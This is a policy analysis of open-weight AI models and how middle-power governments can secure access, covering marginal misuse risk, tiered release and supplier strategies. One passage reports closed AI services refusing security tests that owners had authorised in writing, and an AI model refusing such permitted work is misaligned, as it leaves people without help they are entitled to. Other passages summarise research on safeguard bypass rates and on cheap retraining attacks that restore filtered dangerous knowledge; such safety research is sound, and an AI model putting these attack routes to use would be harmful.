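OpenAI reasoned this way before it released gpt-oss. It trained a copy of the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, compared that copy with existing models, and concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous.

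The answer depends on which existing models the developer compares the release with. Kimi K3, for example, was well behind the best closed models at hacking but ahead of every earlier open model.

| The new open model is | What attackers could use before | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the best open model | A better model, free and unmonitored | Almost nothing |
| Stronger than any open model, but some months behind the best closed ones | Stronger models, with filters and monitoring | Unmonitored use of abilities that some defenders have had for months |
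| Stronger than any closed model | Nothing as good | New abilities, for attackers and defenders on the same day |

K3 belongs in the middle row, where the marginal risk depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. But a customer who keeps trying on a company's service may lose their account, while nobody monitors someone who runs a private copy.

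The cost of hardware gives some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes expensive chips and skilled people. This protection is temporary, since the cost of reaching any given level of AI performance falls quickly.

The months of lag help only if defenders use them to repair software and strengthen other protections. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reads recent work by AISI as evidence that it matters how close a model's dangerous abilities are to the frontier, not just whether its weights are open. On that view, releasing a model that leads the frontier is a much more serious step than releasing one that trails it by half a year.

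Deciding on releases by their marginal risk can miss how risk accumulates. Özcan and colleagues call marginal risk a moving target, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases made an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, every developer could truthfully say its model added little, but attacks would end up 63% more likely to succeed. Each developer also judges the risk of its own model. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's.

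Tse and colleagues address the first problem by adding fixed limits. "Red lines" mark outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do, and "yellow lines" give early warning. They recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model cannot add protections later if it missed something in testing.

The broadest review of the evidence, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leaves open whether openness does more good than harm. It found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model is open-weight, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But it also concluded that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, according to Tse and colleagues.

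### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

If safeguards on an open model are easy to remove, a developer could try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in a study by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used all the text for one model and removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon for others.

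The filter first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total. In the most thorough version, the researchers removed the rest, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the last stage. In a more selective version, a small language model checked the suspicious documents from the last stage and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

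On the harder of two tests of dangerous biology, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid the comparison safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. This would suit a ministry that wants to adapt a model without weakening its safeguards.

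The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. The researchers note that a person who can find such information may not need the model. But when they combined supplied information with retraining, every defence they tested failed. The retraining took 17 hours on two chips, or about $70 at $2 per chip-hour, so the study shows that filtering can withstand a low-budget attack, but not that it can withstand one by a state. An attacker also needs suitable text for retraining, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* suggests protecting specialised datasets because they are often harder to obtain than the models.

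The researchers excluded virology from their tests of harmless knowledge because it overlapped too much with the material they had filtered out. A filtered model might be worse at explaining how a vaccine works, and these tests would not have shown it. The health ministry would have to test this itself.

With filtering, a developer must either leave the knowledge out for everyone or train several models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get several versions of a model from one training run. They added small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. During training, a text on virology always changed the virology module but only sometimes changed the rest of the network, so most of the specialised knowledge collected in the module. Deleting the module removed that knowledge.

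They scored a model on each topic by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. In an experiment on children's stories, their model scored 0.95 on topics whose modules they kept, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. On one topic they removed, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Both scores on the removed topic are well above zero because any children's story teaches a model something about the others. The method also roughly matched filtering in a model with 800 million parameters that had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal worked better in larger models. One training run produced five versions, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models.

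Roland and colleagues tested whether further training would restore the removed knowledge, but they used only about half a million tokens, a six-hundredth of the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. They expect that an attacker with much more data would recover some of the knowledge.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes how to apply a similar idea to a finished mixture-of-experts model. The model's developer adds new experts, moves the dangerous knowledge into them, deletes them before release and removes what remains in the rest of the model. This could suit a company like Moonshot, for which retraining K3 would be expensive. But K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and no one has shown that any of these methods works at that size.

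They also suit biology better than cybersecurity. A vaccination chatbot can work without information on how to alter a virus, but defenders need the same skill as attackers to find software flaws. If Z.ai had removed that skill from GLM 5.2, Hugging Face's staff could not have used the model to investigate the attack on their systems in July 2026.

### The security case for openness

That attack is the best example for people who think open models make the world safer. It came from closed models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, and according to Mishcon de Reya the company took around ten days to identify the problem. Keeping the weights closed did not prevent it, and the safeguards on other companies' closed models hindered the victims. Mishcon de Reya adds that closed services regularly refuse to help with security tests that a system's owner has authorised in writing, so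 testers run open models instead.

In NVIDIA's industry letter of 24 July 2026, the signatories made the same argument in general terms. They wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also argued that outsiders cannot see how closed models fail, whereas a wide range of people can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards.

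Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says the letter was prompted by the release of Kimi K3 and the Trump administration's talk of acting against open models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software for running open models. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google signed only after the letter came out and people had noticed their absence.

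The signatories compare open models with open-source software, which many people consider more secure because anyone can inspect it. The comparison holds for finding faults but is weaker for fixing them. When Linux maintainers publish a repair, users have a strong reason to install it. If a model gives useful advice to terrorists, its developer can publish a safer version, but terrorists will keep using the old one.

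### Concentrated power

Closed models also let a few companies and governments control who may use the most powerful AI. NVIDIA's letter describes these companies as single points of failure. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the US government and Anthropic both demonstrated this power in June 2026, and that their actions are pushing businesses and states towards AI that no one else can switch off.

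Individuals can need the same protection from their own governments. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions and her government can demand them. She may also be unable to pay, because these services generally require a credit card from a bank they trust. If she runs a model on her own laptop, her questions stay there. Gladstein makes the same argument for journalists and election monitors, whose plans the ruling party would like to see.

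Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough for the AI assistants that activists want. A more serious problem is that a repressive government can download the same models, buy far more chips than activists can, and use them to read everyone's messages, with no company able to close the government's account. Open models take power away from the companies that own closed ones, but whether they also help citizens against the state depends on whether citizens or the government make better use of them.

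Both sides have obvious interests. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow. Masnick notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model.

### The case for more caution

Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never supported a ban on open models and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, a danger he thinks does not depend on whether the weights are open. His second fear is misuse, and here he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones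 because developers can hardly monitor or withdraw them.

Amodei doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Defending software is easier because a fix can be distributed within hours, although many users install it late. The industry letter's argument may therefore be right about cyberattacks but wrong about engineered diseases. Governments should judge whether openness helps defenders separately for each type of threat.

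Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all models above a capability threshold, open or closed. Amodei acknowledges that this would have to be global and include China. Mishcon de Reya considers the exemption for weaker models a genuine answer to the charge of regulatory capture, but thinks that AI companies should not set the threshold alone. The firm also doubts that keeping weights closed gives more than temporary protection, since capabilities spread, thieves can steal models and states can train their own.

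Gaining time may still be worthwhile. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their statement was about that research rather than open models, but open releases would make a slowdown harder to enforce. Governments that agreed to slow down could tell a company to stop running a model on its own computers, but they could not do the same for thousands of private copies. They could still limit the chips available for training better models.

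### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a compromise in which the safer a model has proved to be, the more openly its developer would release it. AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would set the thresholds. To publish a model, a developer would make a safety case, a structured argument with precise claims about the model's safety and the evidence for each. The proposals can be arranged in four tiers, which have very different consequences for a country that wants access no one can withdraw.

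| Result of the tests | Who gets the model | Could a foreign company or government cut a country off? |
|---|---|---|
| Below the thresholds for danger | Anyone can download it | No |
| Above a threshold, but valuable for research | Vetted researchers can download it | Not from copies it already has, but it may not get the next model |
| Too risky to hand over | Outsiders can use it in a sandbox without receiving the weights | Yes |
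| Too risky for any open tier | The developer, and perhaps its government | The country has no access to lose |

A country can therefore support tiered release and still have irrevocable access to first-tier models, which are enough for a vaccination chatbot and most office work. But it cannot have irrevocable access to every model, and the report acknowledges that a strict policy might leave most of the world without the most powerful ones.

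The second tier, vetted downloads, could suit governments, which could apply for access much as medical researchers do for sensitive patient data. But one careless or disloyal user is enough to make a model public, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. If 30 governments each held a copy and each had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 45%. Vetted downloads are therefore suitable for models that would do limited damage if they leaked, but not for one that could help someone start a pandemic.

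Whoever vets the users also has power over them, as the US government showed in June 2026 when it restored Mythos to American institutions first. If the US or China alone set the thresholds and approved the users, tiered release would bring back the dependence that open models were supposed to reduce. Middle powers therefore have a strong reason to help set the thresholds, and to have safety institutes that can check whether a model really is too dangerous to share.

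A developer that is unsure can also wait, because a closed model can be opened later. Suppose that a six-month delay keeps 100 governments from using a model that would make each one's AI service, worth $300 million a year, 5% more valuable. Each government loses $7.5 million, or $750 million in all. If the delay has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster, it is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than $75 billion. Very few cyberattacks cost nearly that much, but Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars. With these assumptions, a developer should be much more willing to delay a release over a biological danger than over an ordinary increase in hacking ability.

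A delay is most useful if people prepare during it. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their assessment of risk, so a model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable once hospitals have secured their computers. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations also recommend that makers of custom DNA screen their orders more rigorously. The Centre points out that European funding goes mostly to computing and training models, and comparatively little goes to such defences.

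### Using open models and publishing them

Much of the safety debate is about publishing open models, but a country seeking secure access only needs to use them. Once Moonshot has published Kimi K3, a criminal can download it whether or not a foreign health ministry does, so the ministry's use adds almost nothing to the danger of misuse. Amodei similarly says that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. The ministry still has to protect its own service, because a faulty or hijacked chatbot can harm the citizens who use it.

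A country that publishes its own model takes on more responsibility, but how much depends on the model. OpenEuroLLM's 9-billion-parameter model is far weaker than open models that anyone can already download, so releasing it adds very little risk. The same is true of nearly all the national models described earlier. Their developers should test them and explain their limits, but lengthy reviews for catastrophic misuse would waste money. A fine-tuned version of a strong foreign model needs more care, because the fine-tuning may have weakened its safeguards or added specialised knowledge.

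If several middle powers pooled their money to build an open model near the frontier, they would have to decide before training what to leave out of the data, pay for independent tests, and agree in advance which results would stop publication. Without that agreement, the governments that had paid for the model would be under pressure to release it whatever the tests found.

A country that only uses open models avoids these decisions, but it depends on Moonshot, Z.ai or another developer to publish new versions, which may be more dangerous than the old ones. If those developers set strict thresholds for release, the country may have to keep using an older model. Otherwise, attackers targeting its hospitals and power stations will also have the new model.

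## How does an open-source strategy compare with the alternatives?

A country that builds on open models still lacks the newest closed ones and has little say over what frontier developers do. Governments can pursue such access and influence in other ways. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialise in part of the AI supply chain, align with the United States or China, share capabilities with other countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers. It treats open source mainly as a way to make hedging easier rather than as a separate strategy, because a country can adapt several open models without depending on one company.

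### Several foreign suppliers

Ito (2026) argues in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* that cutting a country off from one frontier model achieves little if the country can quickly switch to another. He thinks a national model would soon be out of date, so governments should learn to test, choose and combine other people's models. Ito, a former Japanese diplomat, co-founded Sakana AI, which develops ways of combining models.

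Using several suppliers costs little beyond engineers and testing, but Washington has authority over every American one. Suppose that in a crisis each American supplier has a 5% chance of failing for its own reasons, and Washington has a 3% chance of cutting off all of them. A country with two American suppliers then has a 3.2% chance of losing both. Adding a third lowers the chance of losing them all only to 3.0%. An open model on domestic servers would keep running whether the suppliers failed or Washington cut them off.

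Adding a Chinese supplier also helps, but Chatham House warns that a country mixing American, Chinese and European technology may attract suspicion from all three, especially in defence. It considers hedging best suited to countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise to make different systems work together. Hedging mainly helps secure access. Most of the money still goes abroad, and being able to switch suppliers gives a country only a little influence over safety.

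### Promises of access

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate standing assurances of access to AI models, like those they seek for energy and defence supplies. The producer state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before doing so, exempt them where possible and offer remedies. Such assurances could preserve access to the best closed models in a crisis, which an open model cannot do.

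As with GPS, it is hard to make the promise believable. Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos for governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before the June 2026 directive cut them off (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

A country can strengthen its position by offering something in return, such as a site for a data centre. The policy analyst Anton Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. He thinks a country that could provide a gigawatt in one to two years would have a good basis for asking a developer for "access parity". Speed also matters more than energy prices or tax breaks in a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its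 life.

Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion, so its owners would have a strong interest in good relations with the host country. But the US government, which can order a cut-off, would bear much less of the loss.

### "Sovereign" products from foreign companies

Foreign companies now sell products that promise governments more control over AI. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed these products for Stanford University in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* and found three main kinds of sovereign cloud.

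| Who runs the cloud | What the customer gains | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|
| The American company, with extra controls | The company cannot read the data if the customer holds the encryption keys | The company still has to obey American orders |
| A local partner, such as France's S3NS, which uses Google's technology | Better protection against foreign demands for data | The underlying technology |
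| Approved local staff, on machines cut off from the company's network | The service can continue if the company disconnects it | The original technology, and perhaps hidden ties to the supplier |

Nvidia sells complete data centres for AI, which it calls "AI factories", and had led or supported them in 25 countries by June 2026. It reportedly earns about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI. OpenAI had agreements in 18 places under its OpenAI for Countries programme. It adapts its models to local languages and needs, but customers cannot inspect or modify them. A company can also easily change its plans, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain.

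Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies selling them. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, promise to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, a promise they would not need to make if their products put European customers beyond the reach of American law. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the brief's authors consults for Google. But the conclusion is unflattering to these companies, so these ties are little reason to doubt it.

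A government can combine these products with open models. A ministry without its own engineers could keep using an open model on a disconnected cloud for some time after a foreign cut-off. But this would cost more than an ordinary cloud, and most of the profit would still go abroad.

### Alignment with one producer state

A country that aligns itself with the United States or China accepts dependence in return for better terms. The United Arab Emirates is Chatham House's main example. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres, and it used its money and energy resources to bargain for advanced models and infrastructure. Few countries could copy the UAE, which has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

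Alignment can provide the newest models quickly and lets a government concentrate on using them. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Ball now works for OpenAI, which would gain if countries took this approach, but a country that uses AI well may still benefit more than one that builds a mediocre model.

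The strategy fails if the superpower changes its priorities, and it may also rule out other strategies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance. Under the draft, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target seems to be China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan joined while also signing up to Pax Silica. But the draft doesn't name China, so it might also cover a project among American allies. Nobody outside the government knows whether the department sent the letter.

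### Strength in the supply chain

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's processors, so American AI depends on ASML and TSMC. Winter-Levy considers such chokepoints valuable in almost every plausible future. They matter most if AI advances quickly and closed models pull far ahead, because the United States would then have the strongest reasons to restrict access.

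This strategy also serves the economic aim better than the others. ASML profits from something scarce, as Teece's theory recommends. But a government cannot create a company like ASML in a few years, and nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s. Chatham House advises countries to concentrate on one or two areas and be able to block foreign takeovers. It regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind as a major strategic loss.

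Cutting off supplies at a chokepoint takes effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's deliveries, TSMC could keep making chips on its existing machines for as long as it could maintain them, while Dutch users of an American API could lose access within hours. The threat of stopping deliveries might deter a long cut-off, but the Netherlands would still need an open model to get through a short one. The United States can also restrict some foreign chip-making equipment that uses American technology.

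Using a chokepoint encourages others to replace it. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers (Bennett School of Public Policy, Cambridge, 2026).

The economist Cristina Caffarra opposes any trade of industrial strengths for access to American models. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she argues that closer integration with American laboratories would make Europe more dependent on them. Open models would reduce this dependence, because a manufacturer can adapt one to its own factory data without giving the data to a competitor or a foreign laboratory.

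### A model built by several countries

The most ambitious alternative is a frontier model that middle powers build and control together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that they could probably assemble enough computing power to produce one in the next few years, but would need much more money to keep up. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. These include people who now work for American companies, many of whom the project would have to persuade to leave.

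*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) took up the idea after the United States cut off Fable. Leicht sees such a project as a last resort if bargaining for access fails, and puts its cost at about $500 billion, according to Reed's summary. Twenty governments sharing that equally over five years would each pay $5 billion a year, more than four times the entire budget of India's national AI mission. *The Future's Not Set* (guywj) suggests that middle powers first pool their chokepoints to negotiate for access, since a failed negotiation would cost far less than a failed model.

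Other proposals cover more than a model or target a narrower market. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) called for a coalition led by Europe, with partners such as India, Japan and Brazil, to offer an alternative to the American and Chinese stacks. It cited a European plan for €300 billion over ten years, while the 2026 Brookings paper projects that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

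That later paper recommends "modular sovereignty". Countries would pool work that needs scale, such as large training runs, and control their own applications. They would begin with AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers may care more about who controls the product than about its price. The plan would build on Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even this project would depend on the United States.

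Brookings thinks governments could best support the effort by buying its products. Public bodies in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Reserving 1% of that for the coalition's products would bring in €20 billion a year, twice the public money available for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Trade rules limit such preferences but allow exceptions for security. Brookings contrasts the aircraft maker Airbus, whose launch customers placed binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for.

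The designs differ in who would benefit. Public AI (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI" with open infrastructure, whereas Brookings proposes giving each member access in return for what it contributes. If the members published the weights, other countries could use the model without paying. If they shared the weights only among themselves, members would have a stronger reason to pay, but outsiders would depend on the group much as they now depend on the United States.

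### Combining the strategies

Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", a method for choosing among these options. A government lists its dependencies in each layer of the AI stack, decides which it can realistically reduce, finds additional suppliers, and uses purchasing rules and technical standards to make switching easier. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open how much to spend and how much dependence to accept.

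Woodward and Rogoyski would add guarantees of access, regional pooling, training and basic computer security to the domestic computers and open-weight fallback described earlier. They think a country with little money would almost certainly gain more security by better protecting its critical infrastructure than by training a model. They note that the United States follows similar advice. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers.

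| Strategy | Access | Value kept at home | Influence over safety | Main cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models on domestic computers | Lasting, but some months behind | Some, from adaptation | A little, from tests and tools | Millions of dollars a year per 100,000 officials | Developers stop publishing good models |
| Several foreign suppliers | Good, if they answer to different governments | Little | Little | Testing and engineers | One government cuts off all of them |
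| Guarantees of access | Newest models | Little | Possibly some, through conditions | Diplomatic concessions, sites or electricity | The other side breaks its promise |
| Foreign "sovereign" products | Depends on who runs them | Little | Almost none | Higher cloud bills | The supplier or its government intervenes |
| Alignment | Newest models, often on good terms | Some, from investment | Little | Money and freedom to work with rivals | The superpower's priorities change |
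| Supply-chain strength | Deters long cut-offs | High | Potentially considerable | Years of investment | Others build substitutes |
| Joint frontier model | Lasting, if it succeeds | Potentially high | High for that model | About $500 billion | Members disagree or fall behind |

### A planner's model

In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025), who work for the consultancy Accenture, model the choice mathematically. A planner divides a fixed budget *B* among data, computing, models and norms (fitting AI to local languages, values and priorities).

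Spending an amount *x* on data, computing or norms produces a capacity of 1 − *e*^(−*ax*), where *a* measures how productively the country spends. Capacity rises from 0 towards 1, with each additional rupee adding less than the one before. Capacity in models follows the same formula plus a bonus, *θDC*, with the total capped at 1. Here *D* is data capacity, *C* is computing capacity and *θ* measures how much the two help each other. If *θ* is 0.4, the bonus is 0.1 when both capacities are 0.5, but only 0.036 when one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, so countries do better when they build data and computing together.

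The sovereignty index is a weighted average of the four capacities:

*S* = *w*₁*D* + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*M* + *w*₄*N*

*M* stands for models and *N* for norms, and the weights add up to 1. The planner also chooses openness, *O*, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks, and tries to make this total as large as possible:

*W* = *αS* + (1 − *α*)*g* ln(1 + *kO*) − *λpO*

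The number *α* is the importance of sovereignty relative to openness. The middle term is the benefit of openness, with *g* and *k* setting its size and how quickly it levels off. The last term is the danger of exposure, where *p* is the exposure that comes with openness and *λ* is the planner's dislike of it. The best level of openness is the point where a little more would add as much danger as benefit:

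*O* = (1 − *α*)*g* ÷ (*λp*) − 1 ÷ *k*

If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, the planner chooses 0 or 1.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that isolation and full openness are rarely the best choices, but this depends on parameter values that they mostly do not estimate. For example, if *g* is 1, *k* is 4 and *λp* is 0.4, the best level of openness is 0.5 when *α* is 0.7, the value they use for India. With the other values unchanged, full openness is best when *α* is 0.5, and complete isolation is best when *α* is 0.9.

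The planner's choice of index weights also determines much of how the budget is split. Suppose the planner has four units of money, one unit would bring capacity in any area to 63%, and there is no bonus for combining data and computing. With equal weights, each area gets a quarter of the budget. If computing has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, computing gets 38%.

Their spending rule also gives different results depending on the unit of currency. They say that each programme's marginal return should exceed 2.2 to 3.1, a threshold based on old estimates of what it costs India to raise public money. But the index isn't measured in money. India's $1.14 billion AI mission could raise it by at most 1, which is 0.88 per billion dollars, below the threshold, or 877 per trillion dollars, far above it. To apply the rule, someone would first have to decide how much money a point of sovereignty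 is worth.

The formula also cannot compare open models with foreign APIs, because it counts both as openness and gives them the same exposure cost. Several of Singh and Sengupta's practical recommendations do not depend on it: they want India to run sensitive public services on domestic computers, put exit clauses in contracts, and adapt models for health and farming instead of trying to build a frontier model.

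### Three kinds of country

The same four questions can help any country choose a mix of options. How much does each option cost per official, including the value lost when access is cut off? Does the country have something that producer states need? Can it supply skilled people to test and adapt models? Could it afford a share of a joint model?

For the first question, this table extends the earlier comparison of Fable and K3 to two other kinds of country. It keeps the same assumptions of an 18-day cut-off every two years, a price for Fable of $180 per official per year, and an open model that is 10% less useful. The rich country and the developing economy each serve 100,000 officials, and the small state serves 30,000. AI saves less money in the developing economy because wages are lower, but engineers also cost less there. The small state needs twenty staff, as many as the larger countries,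 so it pays more per official.

| Dollars per official per year | Rich research power | Large developing economy | Small rich state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed value of the service | 3,000 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Cost of running an open model | 50 | 25 | 120 |
| Total cost: rent Fable, no fallback | 254 | 195 | 254 |
| Total cost: rent Fable, open model in reserve | **241** | 207 | 311 |
| Total cost: open model every day | 350 | **85** | 420 |

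A rich country with strong research, such as Britain, should pay for access to the best models and keep an open one in reserve. It should use its specialists in testing frontier models, its market and its supply-chain strengths to negotiate guarantees. Woodward and Rogoyski consider Britain's remaining risk mainly diplomatic, because the country can buy everything it needs except continued access to American frontier models.

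A joint frontier model could be worthwhile for this country if open models stayed far behind closed ones. Suppose AI is worth $3,000 a year to each of 10 million workers. Permanently losing closed models and using open ones that are 10% less useful would cost $3 billion a year, less than the country's $5 billion share of the joint project. The project would be worth its price only if open models were more than about 17% less useful and the joint model matched the closed ones.

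For a large developing economy, such as India or Brazil, the price of Fable matters more than the risk of losing access to it. Such a country should use open models for most daily work and rent closed ones for tasks such as cyber defence. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says Chinese open models are already good enough for most business work. The country can also offer a large market and data in languages that foreign developers serve poorly. A joint frontier model would compete with more urgent needs.

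Renting Fable would become cheaper overall if the open model were more than 28% less useful, or if Anthropic offered Brazil a price below about $70 per official. Brazil also now needs American licences for advanced chips, and if it could not get enough of them, it would have to rent open models from hosts in several countries.

A small rich state, such as Estonia, would spend more on its own reserve than the reserve would save. If sharing staff and computers with neighbours cut the reserve's cost to $50 per official, renting Fable with a reserve would cost $241, less than having no fallback. The state could also contribute a specialised safety test, which takes far fewer people to build than a model does. A poorer small state would do better to use the shared open model every day.

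This depends on the neighbours keeping the service available in a crisis, when they might need all the computers themselves. If the small state expected an 18-day cut-off every year, its own reserve would only just pay for itself.
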